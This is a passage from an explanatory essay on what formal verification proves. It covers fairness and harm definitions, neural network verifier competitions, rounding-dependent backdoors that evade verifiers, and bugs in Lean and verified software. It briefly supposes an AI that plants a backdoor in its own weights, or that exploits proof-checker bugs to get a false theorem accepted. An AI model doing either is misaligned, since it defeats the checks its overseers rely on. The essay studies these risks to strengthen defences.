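Suppose a program predicts who will reoffend in two groups of 1,000 people, with a precision of 0.8 and a miss rate of 0.2 in each. Half of group A will reoffend, but only a fifth of group B will.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Will reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly flagged (80% of them) | 400 | 160 |
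| All flagged (so that 80% of flags are correct) | 500 | 200 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Won't reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| False-positive rate | 20% | 5% |

Someone in group A who would never reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged as someone similar in group B. This gap follows from the groups' different base rates and can arise without any bug or prejudice in the program.

The developer can close the gap, but only by opening another. If group B stays as it is, she has these choices for group A:

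| What she makes equal | Precision in A | Miss rate in A | False-positive rate in A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precision and miss rate | 80% | 20% | 20% |
| Miss rate and false-positive rate | 94% | 20% | 5% |
| Precision and false-positive rate | 80% | 80% | 5% |
| Group B, for comparison | 80% | 20% | 5% |

When base rates differ between groups, a program that catches some reoffenders can make all three measures equal only if it never flags anyone wrongly. Better predictions would shrink the gaps, which is a good reason to improve the program, but nobody expects predictions about crime to be perfect.

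Another rule requires a program to treat two people the same if they differ only in an attribute such as sex. Engineers can satisfy this rule, and easily prove that they have, by never giving the program that information. The program could still have very different false-positive rates for men and women, because their base rates differ.

Different definitions protect different people. A person who won't reoffend cares about the false-positive rate, a judge who sees a flag wants to know its precision, and a future victim would want few false negatives. Choosing whose interests to put first is a political decision that a proof assistant can't settle, because it will accept a correct proof about any of these definitions. Such a proof also assumes the base rates, which usually come from arrest records and may be too high for a group that the police watch more closely.

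### Harm and withheld benefits

The definition of harm is also disputed, even though "do not harm the patient" sounds less political than fairness. Philosophers have argued for decades about what it means to harm someone, and two groups of computer scientists published rival formal definitions in 2022.

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, compare what happened to a person with what would have happened under a default action, such as doing nothing. If *U* measures how well things go for her, the harm is

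max(0, *U*(default action) − *U*(actual action)).

They illustrate why this matters with two treatments for a disease that half of patients survive untreated. One cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80% survive. The other cures 80% and kills the remaining 20% through an allergic reaction. Both treatments have the same survival rate, but only the second harms anyone, because half of the people it kills, or 10% of all patients, would have lived without it.

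*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm relative to a default level of wellbeing instead of a default action. Roughly, an action harms someone if it causes her to end up below that level when some alternative would have led to a better outcome. The test for causation can hold some other events fixed as they actually happened.

Holding events fixed helps when a backup cause would have led to the same outcome. For example, a nurse gives a patient a fatal overdose at noon, and if she hadn't, a faulty pump would have given the same overdose five minutes later. The patient would be dead either way, so the basic counterfactual formula gives a harm of zero. Beckers and colleagues can hold fixed the fact that the pump delivered nothing. The patient would then have lived without the nurse's overdose, so the nurse harmed him, which is surely right.

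The two definitions can lead to different conclusions when somebody withholds a benefit. Suppose Alice decides not to give Bob her golf clubs. He would have been better off with them, but few people would say that she harmed him. Under the counterfactual formula, she didn't harm him if the default action is to keep the clubs. Under the rival definition, the answer depends on Bob's default level. If his default is life without clubs, he hasn't fallen below it, so she didn't harm him. But if a thief has just stolen Bob's own clubs, the theft counts as harm only if his default is having clubs. In that case Alice has harmed him too, because she could have restored him to that level and didn't.

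Richens and colleagues support this objection with another example. An officer could swim out to rescue a drowning soldier. If the officer goes, one gunman will shoot the soldier, and if he stays, another will. The officer stays, and the second gunman kills the soldier. The soldier would have died either way, so the counterfactual formula assigns the officer no harm. The rival definition allows us to hold fixed the fact that the first gunman didn't shoot. Neither gunman would then have fired if the officer had gone, and the soldier would have lived, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier. Setting the default level so low that death doesn't fall below it would clear the officer, but it would also clear the gunman who killed the soldier.

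This is a good objection, but the nurse and officer cases have almost the same causal structure. In both, a backup cause would have led to the death if the nurse or officer had acted differently, and the definition switches that backup off. Most people distinguish the cases because the nurse killed someone and the officer only failed to help. A formula that gets both cases right probably has to include that distinction. Richens and colleagues can also calculate the harm along only one causal path, which would classify the nurse's act as harmful, but then someone has to choose the path.

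Their own definition depends heavily on the choice of default action. Suppose an insulin pump withholds a dose and the patient's glucose rises to a dangerous level. If the default is her usual dose, the pump has harmed her. If the default is to deliver nothing, it hasn't, because she is no worse off than she would have been without the pump. Under that second default, engineers could correctly prove that a pump that never delivers insulin never harms anyone, even though a diabetic patient who relied on it could die.

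### Later replies about harm

In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern went on to ask how much harm an action does. They argue that the obvious method, adding up the expected harm to each person, can give unacceptable answers. For example, if a headache counts as 0.001 and a death as 100, a policy that gives a million people a headache scores 1,000, ten times the score of a policy that kills one person. They discuss alternatives from decision theory, so people who agree about what harm is can still disagree about how to total it.

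Other critics doubt that doctors should use counterfactual harm at all. A randomised trial of either treatment above would find that 80% of patients survive with it and 50% without. Those figures are compatible with a treatment that harms nobody and with one that harms up to 20% of patients, because no trial can observe the same person both treated and untreated. A verifier proving a limit on counterfactual harm therefore needs a model of how the treatment works, and survival rates alone can't confirm that model.

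In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals* (2023), the statisticians Dawid and Senn called a similar proposal from Judea Pearl and others dangerously misguided. They defended ordinary decision theory, which compares the expected results of each option. On that view the two treatments are equally good. This seems hard to deny for a patient choosing between them, since she has an 80% chance of living either way. But a court deciding whether a drug killed her would care a great deal about the difference. Sarvet and Stensrud concluded in the same year that the choice of how to define "harm" in personalised medicine has practical consequences for medical decisions and is open to dispute.

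An engineer can still prove useful things about a pump, such as that glucose stays above 70 in her world model, and every party to the dispute would understand the result. But the brochure would be misleading if it called this a proof that the pump does no harm.

### What it means for a theory to exist

Experts sometimes agree on even a difficult definition. In late October 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that quantum Yang–Mills theory exists. The theory comes from equations that Yang and Mills wrote in 1954, and versions of it describe every fundamental force except gravity.

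Physicists use Yang-Mills theory every day, but as 4 gravitons' *Yang-Mills Exists* (2026), a post on a physics blog, explains, they work with well-tested approximations and simulations. Mathematicians wanted a proof that the exact theory exists, which meant defining it by axioms and showing that it makes sense.

There is more than one set of axioms for quantum field theory. In *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, the official description of the million-dollar prize problem, Jaffe and Witten ask for axioms at least as strong as two sets that specialists already used. But such axioms describe what any acceptable quantum field theory must be like, and theories much simpler than Yang–Mills also satisfy them. In March 2026, Douglas, Hoback and colleagues reported in *Formalization of QFT* that they had checked in Lean that a "free" theory, whose particles never interact, satisfies one variant of the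 axioms in four dimensions. A theorem stating only that some four-dimensional theory obeys these axioms would therefore have repeated a known result. The new theorem had to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills.

OpenAI gave its proof to the physicist David Gross, a Nobel laureate, who formed a committee of five. In its 3 November statement in *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), the committee said it had checked that the definitions and problem statements matched the standard ones in physics and mathematics. It also compared the Lean version with the informal argument.

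On 25 November, Douglas and colleagues reported for the committee that the hard question was "whether the theorem proved is the one announced", since a computer determines whether the proof is valid. The theorem OpenAI first offered as a test of its claim was "a bit too weak" to establish that the theory was Yang–Mills. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

The physicist who writes the blog 4 gravitons hadn't expected AI to take on this problem so soon. From outside, the field seemed to have a wide variety of assumptions and objections. One person might be sure he had solved the problem while another found his solution totally unsatisfactory. Convincing people that an approach worked seemed as much a social problem as a mathematical one. By early November, he thought he had probably been wrong about that.

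It helped that the committee could ask for a stronger theorem without anyone having to give up the weaker one. Requiring higher precision from a program like COMPAS, by contrast, usually makes it miss more reoffenders. The members also knew the definitions unusually well. Jaffe had co-written the prize problem, and Michael Douglas had worked on the Lean proof about the free theory.

Despite their expertise, they drew criticism for withholding OpenAI's material while they checked it. They replied that the weak theorem, together with OpenAI's failure to credit earlier work properly, was a good argument for a short, fixed delay before release. But they thought the physics community should decide on any such policy, and they would stop delaying releases in the meantime. They published the rest of the material the same day, marked as unassessed. That seems wise, because it's easier to doubt a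 definition that five people have approved in private than one that anybody can challenge.

### The word "verified"

Most formal proofs will never be reviewed by a committee chaired by a Nobel laureate. People will hear that something is "formally verified" or "checked in Lean" and decide for themselves how much weight to give that. Buzzard, on the Xena blog, describes two common reactions to the mathematics papers OpenAI published in October. Some people think the papers with Lean code must be correct. Others cite the July kernel bug and AI's tendency to cheat, and conclude that Lean code is very weak evidence. He thinks both groups are wrong, and that the code is good evidence once somebody has run the right tests on it.

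Keles wants people to stop using the phrase "formally verified software" as soon as possible. He wants them to talk instead about "formally verifying X properties of Y" and to list what they proved, what they didn't prove and what they are trusting.

The phrase "formally verified" used to cause less harm. When researchers applied it to the seL4 operating-system core or the CompCert compiler, their colleagues assumed that the proven properties weren't trivial, because verification took years and proving trivial ones would have damaged a researcher's reputation. Other experts reviewed these systems and built on them, and still found bugs. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of "formally verified" software perhaps a thousandfold, and reviewers can't examine all of it as closely.

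He also thinks that for some software no single notion of correctness exists. He compares a database to a car's engine, which has a clear job that engineers can define mathematically, and a user interface to the car's seat, which depends on taste, guidelines and what customers ask for. One can prove particular facts about a seat, such as how much weight it will bear, but he considers it hopeless to verify that a seat is correct. Fairness and harm seem to be like the seat, although people badly want them to have clear mathematical definitions.

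Keles's proposal is good and takes almost no effort to adopt. The maker of the clothing network would have to say that, for 34% of the test images, no change of up to 0.1 to any pixel can alter the correct label. This is clumsier and harder to market than "verified robust", but a customer could tell whether it covers what she needs.

Naming the property that was proved won't always be enough. The seller of a program like COMPAS might announce that it had proved a precision of 80% in both groups. A judge could understand that claim and still not realise that, among people who would never reoffend, those in one group are four times as likely to be flagged as those in the other. To show this, the seller would also have to publish the false-positive rate for each group, even if the rates were unfavourable.

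## Whether the proof covers the system that runs

Even a seller who publishes every relevant figure has described only a model of the system, and the product may not match it. In most proofs about neural networks, the network is a function of exact real numbers, but the network in a car runs on a chip that rounds its arithmetic. Verified programs also depend on compilers, drivers and libraries that nobody has verified. For neural networks, it is often too hard to prove anything useful even about the exact function.

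### Bounds and cases

Most of the networks people verify use a simple unit called a ReLU, which passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero:

ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*).

Two of these units are enough to compute the size of a number without its sign:

|*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*).

If *x* is −0.4, the first unit outputs 0, the second outputs 0.4, and the sum is 0.4.

Suppose *x* can be anything between −1 and 1, and an engineer wants to prove that the output is at most 1.5. The claim is true because the output never exceeds 1. The simplest method is to find the range of each unit's output and add the ranges. Both *x* and −*x* lie between −1 and 1, so each unit outputs between 0 and 1, and the sum lies between 0 and 2. The upper bound of 2 is correct but too loose to prove the claim, because it allows for both units outputting 1 together, which would require *x* to be both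 1 and −1.

The engineer can fix this by splitting the problem into two cases:

- If *x* is between 0 and 1, the first unit outputs at most 1 and the second outputs exactly 0.
- If *x* is between −1 and 0, the first unit outputs exactly 0 and the second outputs at most 1.

The sum is at most 1 in both cases, which proves the claim.

Each extra undecided unit can double the number of cases, because the unit may be on or off in each existing case. Ten undecided units can produce 1,024 cases, and 300 can produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in *Reluplex* (2017) that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on all of them.

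Better bounds can avoid many of the splits. When *z* is between −1 and 1, ReLU(*z*) never rises above the straight line (*z* + 1)/2. The output of the two-unit network is therefore at most

(*x* + 1)/2 + (−*x* + 1)/2 = 1.

The two *x* terms cancel, which proves the claim without splitting it into cases. In deeper networks the lines usually fit less well with each layer, so the best verifiers also split the problem into cases and check many of them at once on graphics chips.

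### What verifiers can handle

VNN-COMP is an annual competition for verifiers. Each verifier receives a network, a property and a time limit, and has to prove the property or find an input that violates it. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the results for 13 verifiers in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The main track had 3,373 questions about 467 networks. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the questions (94%), with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples.

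These are the winner's results on some of the benchmarks:

| Network's task | Parameters in the largest network | Questions | Proved | Disproved | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classify sentences | 4,000 | 1,080 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| Advise aircraft how to turn | 13,000 | 186 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Classify photos (small transformers) | 76,000 | 200 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Predict settings for a power grid | 680,000 | 69 | 62 | 6 | 1 |
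| Classify photos (Tiny ImageNet) | 3.6 million | 200 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| Classify photos (VGG-16) | 138 million | 18 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verifiers now handle the aircraft networks much faster than they did in 2017. When Katz and colleagues used these networks of 300 units each as a test that year, some questions took days and others never finished. In 2026, three verifiers answered all 186 questions within a limit of about two minutes per question, and the winner often needed less than three seconds.

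The winner's overall score of 94% falls to 91% without the tiny sentence classifiers, which account for almost a third of the questions. The sentence benchmark also leaves out most of the system it represents. A language model turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and a small network sorts those numbers into two classes, for example to recognise when someone is asking a chatbot whether it is human. The verifiers examine only the small network, checking whether it gives the right answer for every point in a box drawn around several paraphrases of a sentence. In most cases the network got at least one point wrong, though that point may not correspond to any sentence a person could type.

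The VGG-16 results show that size alone doesn't make a network hard to verify. Some of the VGG-16 questions allow a change to only one pixel, which leaves most units firmly on or off. The transformers are over a thousand times smaller, but the winner had much more difficulty verifying them. Their results matter because language models have the same basic design. The benchmark's designers had already simplified the transformers to two or three layers, and these networks classify only about 60% of ordinary test photos correctly.

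Another verifier, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions. This may be a real advance, but the benchmark can't confirm it because its designers had removed most of the photos for which they could find a counterexample. A program that always answered "proved" would probably have scored just as well.

Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but it then tends to perform worse. Ladner and colleagues describe networks trained to sort small photos into ten classes and to withstand changes of about 3% in each pixel's brightness. These networks classify about 57% of unaltered photos correctly, and a verifier can prove that they withstand the changes on about 35% of photos.

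### Who checks the verifier?

VNN-COMP deducts 150 points for each wrong answer and awards 10 for a right one. Eight of the 13 verifiers gave at least one wrong answer or failed to support a claimed counterexample. Agate, an unfinished project by one developer, had 955 of these failures, and he reports a last-minute bug that made its counterexamples invalid. NeuralSAT, which came fourth, had 94. The winner had one, on a benchmark whose designers hide counterexamples to expose false proofs.

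Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it. Checking a claim that no counterexample exists is much harder, because the competition doesn't yet require a proof that another program could examine. Users therefore have to trust the entire verifier, whereas users of a proof assistant have to trust only its kernel. The organisers hope to require checkable proofs eventually.

The second-placed verifier, Vibecheck, makes this more pressing. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created it in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8. It settled 3,108 questions in the competition without a recorded error, so AI can clearly help people build excellent verifiers. But this record is evidence from testing, and a verifier is meant to provide stronger evidence than testing does.

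The field is also growing. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 contest had eight teams and 16 main benchmarks. The 2026 contest had 24.

### Language models

No network in the 2026 contest was larger than VGG-16, an image classifier from 2014. Kimi K2, an open-weight language model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGG-16.

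Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, acknowledge that verifiers don't yet scale to a complete language model, so they verify one layer at a time. Interpretability researchers often study a model through simplified stand-ins for its layers, whose active features have labels people can read. An auditor might block a request because the active features concern pathogens. When Ladner and Althoff replaced words with synonyms, many of the active features changed, and the same auditor might have let the request through.

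They then proved limits on how far a stand-in can differ from its layer. For GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the limits were looser in later layers. Deliberate attacks also produced larger differences there, so the looser limits weren't only due to a weakness in the verifier. Special training reduced the proven limit for one layer by about 90%.

These proofs start from a region of values inside the network, not from the text a user types. Ladner and Althoff couldn't carry a whole set of possible sentences through the earlier layers, so they collected the values that altered sentences produced at each layer and drew a region around them. Another sentence might produce values outside that region, and the proof would not cover it.

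Ladner and Althoff also found that replacing a single word with a synonym changed GPT-2's prediction of the next word in 21% of the sentences where they tried it. A faster verifier would not help prove that GPT-2 withstands such replacements, because the claim is false. Verifying language models requires both better verifiers and models that have the properties to be proved.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks next-word predictions for all of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. It approximates the network's behaviour near an input and multiplies the estimated error by a safety factor. With a factor of 1.5, some certified results were wrong. With a factor of 2, there were no errors in the 450 test cases, which included some on a smaller model, but at one setting the share of predictions it could certify fell from 54% to 40%. A factor chosen this way may work well in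 practice, but the tests don't rule out an input that needs a larger one, so the result is closer to a careful test than a proof.

### Proofs of average performance

A claim about every input is often false or impossible to prove. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) instead proves lower bounds on a network's average accuracy.

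"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 small transformers trained to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible lists, few enough for a computer to check them all. This check shows that the networks are right 99.92% of the time on average. Checking every list is a valid proof, but each extra number in the list multiplies the number of cases by 64.

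Gross and colleagues found shorter proofs by working out how the networks do the task. A network gives each number in the list a weight and copies the numbers to its output in proportion to their weights. Raising a number by one multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so 53 gets roughly 40 times the weight of 50. The largest number usually dominates the output, and the order of the list hardly matters. Researchers can therefore reason about simpler lists, with at most three different values, instead of checking every list.

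| Method | Arithmetic operations | Proven average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every list | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check simpler lists | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the pattern of weights | 2²¹ | 70.2% |

Checking only simpler lists takes about four million times less work than trying every list, and the proven accuracy falls by less than five percentage points. It falls much more with the shortest proof in the table, because the explanation of the network is incomplete. Each network has small parts that look like noise, and a proof has to assume that they combine in the worst possible way. Suppose there are 100 unexplained effects, each of at most 0.01. If they behave like random noise, they will typically add up to about 0.1, but a proof that uses no other information about them has to allow for a total of 1.

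The problem gets worse with depth. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) outlines how one might build such proofs from crosscoders, which describe a network's activity across several layers as a list of features. If the description is wrong by at most ε at one layer, and the next layer can magnify differences by a factor of up to *K*, the error after that layer is at most

*K*ε + any new error.

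With *K* = 2, an initial error of 0.001 could grow to about 4 after twelve layers, even if no layer added error of its own. The paper therefore presents its construction as possible in principle. It also cites 2025 work by Wu and colleagues in which a more detailed explanation of a network gave a tighter bound without a longer proof. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that such methods still work only on small models.

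Proofs of average accuracy would be useful for comparing models, but they offer little protection against an attacker. A network could be right 95% of the time and still fail on every list that begins with 63, since fewer than 2% of lists do. An attacker who discovered this would send only those lists. The average also depends on which inputs people expect, and users may send different ones.

### Rounding

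Computers store most numbers only approximately. The common format called double precision keeps 53 binary digits, so just above 2⁵³ it can represent only even numbers. If a computer adds 1 to 2⁵³ in this format, it rounds the answer back to 2⁵³. The order of a sum can therefore change the result:

(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0

(2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1

In exact arithmetic, both results are 1. Neural networks add long lists of numbers, and the order of addition depends on the chip, the software and how many inputs the computer processes together.

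In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) hid backdoors in a network that reads handwritten digits. They added a unit whose output depends on the order or precision of the arithmetic, and wired it so that certain outputs would scramble the network's answers. The network read about 98% of test digits correctly when the backdoor was inactive and 0.11% when it was active. One version failed when a graphics chip processed images one at a time but worked normally when the same chip processed ten together.

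Szász and colleagues then ran eight verifiers on these networks, in ten configurations. All ten missed at least two of the four kinds of backdoor. They caught the easiest backdoor that depends on the order of addition, but missed the hardest order-dependent one and the one that depends on precision. None of the eight computer set-ups they tried activated the hardest backdoor, although the order of addition that triggers it is possible.

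Earlier attacks had exploited rounding errors inside the verifier. Exact arithmetic would stop those attacks but not the new one, because the verifier would still be analysing a different network from the one that runs.

The attack requires someone to tamper with the network. In an honestly trained network, rounding usually changes the scores only slightly, so it matters mainly when two answers are almost tied. But people want proofs about AI partly to use systems they don't trust. A hostile developer, or an AI that can alter its own weights, might plant such a backdoor.

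Engineers can close the gap by fixing the hardware, the precision and the exact order of every sum, and using a verifier that follows the same order. Szász and colleagues show that even simple interval bounds are reliable under these conditions. However, the conditions make the system less flexible. For example, a company that serves a language model to many users could not vary how it groups their requests from one moment to the next unless it proved that every possible grouping is safe. Engineers can also use arithmetic with a fixed number of decimal or binary places, which makes the rounding error easier to limit in advance.

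The organisers of VNN-COMP had to decide what counts as a counterexample when rounding can change the result. In earlier years they allowed small violations of a question's limits, so one verifier could prove a property while another received credit for a counterexample that was valid only because of the allowance. In 2026 they required the input to satisfy the limits exactly and ran each network in a fixed software environment. A counterexample that worked only within an output tolerance of 0.0001 still earned the verifier its points, but it didn't count against rivals that had proved the property. Ladner and colleagues concede that no such rule can settle the closest cases for every computer.

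### Verified programs with bugs

Conventional programs are much easier to verify than neural networks, but verified programs have bugs too. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues tested C compilers by generating random programs and comparing the results. They found hundreds of bugs in ordinary compilers. They also tested CompCert, which has a proof that its output behaves as the source program requires, and after about six years of processor time they had found no errors in the verified parts that optimise code.

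They did find errors in the front end, the part that reads the program's text, which nobody had verified at the time. Another problem was in the model of the PowerPC processor. One instruction has only 16 bits for a number, so the number must lie between −32,768 and 32,767, but the model didn't include this limit. CompCert produced that instruction with the number −44,432. The program that turns instructions into machine code rejected it, so the mistake was harmless, but the proof had allowed an instruction that the real processor doesn't have.

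Distributed systems, in which several computers cooperate over a network, have even more connections to unverified software. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three verified systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs, some of which could crash servers or return wrong results. Most were in the code that connects the verified program to the operating system, files and network. For example, a crash while Verdi was saving its state could lose data, because the code that wrote the file didn't do what the proof assumed. Other bugs were in specifications and verification tools. The researchers found no errors in the verified protocols themselves.

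The lean-zip project provides a more recent example. Ten AI agents wrote this compression program and proved theorems about it in Lean. One theorem covers all data smaller than a gigabyte:

decompress(compress(*data*)) = *data*.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt in April 2026 to break a program verified in Lean. The author removed the theorems and documentation so that Claude wouldn't give up after seeing that the code was verified, then asked Claude to attack the program. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours. They found no memory errors in the verified code in almost 106 million runs.

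They did find a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting software that every Lean program uses. Before reading *n* bytes, the runtime set aside *n* + 24 bytes of memory. It stored that total in 64 bits, so the count started again from zero at 2⁶⁴. A malicious ZIP file of only 156 bytes could claim to contain 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes, which made the total

(2⁶⁴ − 1 + 24) mod 2⁶⁴ = 23.

The runtime would set aside 23 bytes and then try to read vastly more data into them. The bug was in every version of Lean 4 up to that point.

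The fuzzers also crashed lean-zip's archive reader, which had no theorems about it. The reader used the size stated in the file without checking it and tried to allocate more memory than the computer had. The standard unzip program avoids this by comparing the stated size with the actual size of the file.

The theorem above couldn't have ruled out either bug, because it concerns data that lean-zip has compressed itself, and an attacker can write a file by hand. Claude, which didn't know about the proofs, attributed the lack of memory errors in the verified code largely to Lean's type system, which prevents many such errors even without proofs. So the experiment is strong evidence that the verified code is safe to run, but weaker evidence that the proofs are the reason.

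A proof about the final machine code would have had to cover the faulty runtime function, because that function is part of the program that runs. This is a good reason to prefer such proofs for software that attackers can reach. But as Keles points out, they still leave a large trusted base, including models of the machine and of how Linux runs a program. Both models need to be tested against the systems they describe.

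### Bugs in the checker

Tests of CompCert, the distributed systems and lean-zip found bugs only outside the verified parts. A bug in a proof checker is more worrying because it could affect any theorem. Lean's developers fixed several such bugs in the summer of 2026, and their details show how much protection a second check provides.

Release notes from Lean (2026) describe a bug that Patrick Hulin found in July with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. A hostile program could use it to make the kernel accept any theorem, but only by running inside the same process as the kernel, where cruder attacks were already possible. The bug did not affect comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for proofs from untrusted sources. Comparator checks a finished proof separately from the program that produced it, against a statement the user already trusts.

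Kumar's false disproof of the Collatz conjecture relied on a more serious bug, which the developers fixed six days later. The kernel failed to check some parts of certain nested definitions, and according to Lean's notes, a false proof could exploit this even when the user ran comparator. The developers confirmed in the notes on a later release that some false proofs get past comparator unless the user also runs an external checker such as nanoda.

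Another bug supports Paulson's doubts about independent checkers. When Lean's kernel couldn't determine what kind of expression it had, it sometimes continued instead of rejecting the expression, which made it possible to prove a contradiction. According to Lean's notes, nanoda accepted the false proof too. The developers believe that a third checker, lean4lean, doesn't have the bug. People who write a second checker may misunderstand the same rule as those who wrote the first, or copy their design, so two checkers can be less independent than they seem. This is a reason to use more checkers with different designs, and not to treat agreement between two of them as conclusive.

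Paulson, who created Isabelle, acknowledges that people have found soundness bugs in it and in many other proof assistants besides Lean. These bugs give mathematicians little reason to doubt honest proofs, because the known false proofs exploit peculiar constructions that someone would be unlikely to write by accident. But an AI under pressure to make Lean accept a theorem might search for such a construction. The same AI tools can also help people find such bugs. Trail of Bits was trying out a new method of code review with GPT-5.6 when it found the faulty text-handling function that made a bogus proof of Fermat's Last Theorem appear checked. The bug affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1.

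Anyone using a verification tool that relies on a solver has to trust a much larger program. TBTL's *A Soundness Bug in cvc5's Finite Field Split Solver* describes an error in cvc5, a widely used solver, caused by a misplaced overflow check. TBTL found and fixed the bug while testing its own verifier for zero-knowledge programs, which let people prove a fact without revealing the data behind it. The bug could have invalidated proofs about such programs even if their specifications were correct. A solver that also produces a proof for a small, separate checker would reduce this risk, and the organisers of VNN-COMP want neural network verifiers to do the same.

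All these safeguards require somebody to run the checker. When Anthropic asked Kevin Buzzard to look at Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, he tried to compile it on his own computer and quickly ran out of memory. As he recounts on Xena, he told Anthropic that he couldn't make any claims about the proof until he had seen it compile. The company gave him temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory, where the proof compiled. A reader without such a machine has to take somebody else's word that the kernel accepted the proof.

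## The cost of rewriting and rechecking

Mathematicians will never change the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem, so Buzzard may need that borrowed machine only once. Software changes all the time, and each change to a verified program can bring four costs:

- Programmers may have to rewrite code in a form that they can prove things about.
- Someone has to repair the proof wherever the change broke it.
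- A computer has to run the checker again.
- People have to reread the parts of the specification and assumptions that the change affects.

Until recently, writing and repairing proofs took so much effort that the other items hardly mattered. AI has greatly reduced that effort, and the reading now looks like the hardest item to reduce.

### What seL4 cost

The best records of effort come from seL4, the verified operating-system core that DARPA's helicopter used. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein et al. (2014) put designing and coding seL4 at 2.2 person-years, and proving that its C code matches its specification at 20.5. About nine of those 20.5 went into tools and libraries that other projects could reuse. The team later spent 4.1 person-years proving security properties and about two more extending the proof to the machine code.

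The seL4 team has published two estimates of how much more effort a verified system takes than an ordinary one. Klein et al. say about twice as much, while Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, say about five times. The higher figure is for seL4 itself, whose code and correctness proof took 22.7 person-years, between five and six times the four that a standard cost model predicts for an ordinary system of its size. The lower figure is a forecast that a second system of the same kind would take eight person-years, because its builders could reuse the tools.

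seL4 cost $362 a line, or $127 a line on the forecast for a second system. Klein et al. compare this with a rule of thumb of $1,000 a line for software certified to a high level of security, so seL4 was cheap by that standard. microkerneldude's *Verified software can and will be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016), a blog post, blames labour for most of the remaining expense.

Trustworthy Systems, the group behind seL4, counts 200,000 lines of handwritten proof for 7,500 verified lines of C, or about 27 lines of proof per line of C. Dividing by all 8,700 lines of C, including unverified start-up code, gives Kleppmann's figure of 23. The proofs have since grown to more than 600,000 lines for about 10,000 lines of C, as the team proved more properties and supported more hardware. All of these proofs must still hold whenever the code changes.

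Other projects have needed much less proof per line of code. When Xavier Leroy described the CompCert compiler in 2009, it had about 42,000 lines in the proof assistant Rocq. The compiler made up 14% of these and the proof 76%, or between five and six lines of proof for each line of compiler. The ratio is lower partly because Leroy wrote the compiler in Rocq's own language, which is much easier to reason about than C.

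### Small changes and expensive ones

Klein et al. couldn't find a general formula for the cost of a change, but they recorded what several changes to seL4 had cost:

| Change | Writing it | Proving seL4 correct again |
|---|---|---|
| A small local optimisation | About a day | 2–3 days |
| A new call that bundles several existing ones | A day | About a week at most |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Several person-months | 1.5–2 person-years |
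| Single-use permissions to answer a message | Not reported | About a person-year |

The amount of code that changes is a poor guide to how much proof work is needed. The single-use permissions in the last row affected less than 5% of the code, but the new proofs took 17% as much effort as the original ones. seL4 controls access with capabilities, which are tokens that let a program use a resource such as a region of memory. Previously, seL4 created and deleted capabilities only under tightly controlled conditions. With the single-use kind, it had to create one whenever a message arrived and delete it after the reply, in the middle of other operations. This broke several invariants, and the team had to prove the revised ones for the whole system.

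Suppose an operating system has 50 operations and 100 invariants. The proof has to show that every operation preserves every invariant, which takes 5,000 small proofs. Rewriting one operation means revisiting at most 100 of them. Changing 40 invariants means revisiting 40 × 50 = 2,000, even if the programmer has altered only a few lines of code.

Engineers can reduce the amount they have to re-prove after a change by building proofs in layers. The seL4 team proved that the C code matches a detailed design, that the design matches a shorter abstract specification, and that the abstract specification has the security properties. When engineers make the C code faster, they usually have to redo only the proof that it matches the design. The security proofs also took less work because of the layers. The team spent 7.4 person-months proving on the abstract specification that programs can't alter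 data without permission, about a tenth of the time it estimates a direct proof about the code would have taken.

Verification leads people to forgo some changes to their software. Verified seL4 could pass a message between programs in 227 processor cycles, while the team's fastest unverified version needed 188. Klein et al. saw no fundamental obstacle to verifying the faster version, but each further optimisation gained less and still needed new proofs. However, the team never had to change the verified code to fix implementation bugs, one of the most common reasons for changing software.

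The effort a change will take is hard to predict. In *Provably Trustworthy Systems*, Klein and colleagues report that effort rose in proportion to the number of lines of proof changed, but a manager learns that number only once the work is over. On the seL4 mailing list, a member of the team called predicting the cost of new proofs "a bit of a black art".

### Repairing proofs before AI

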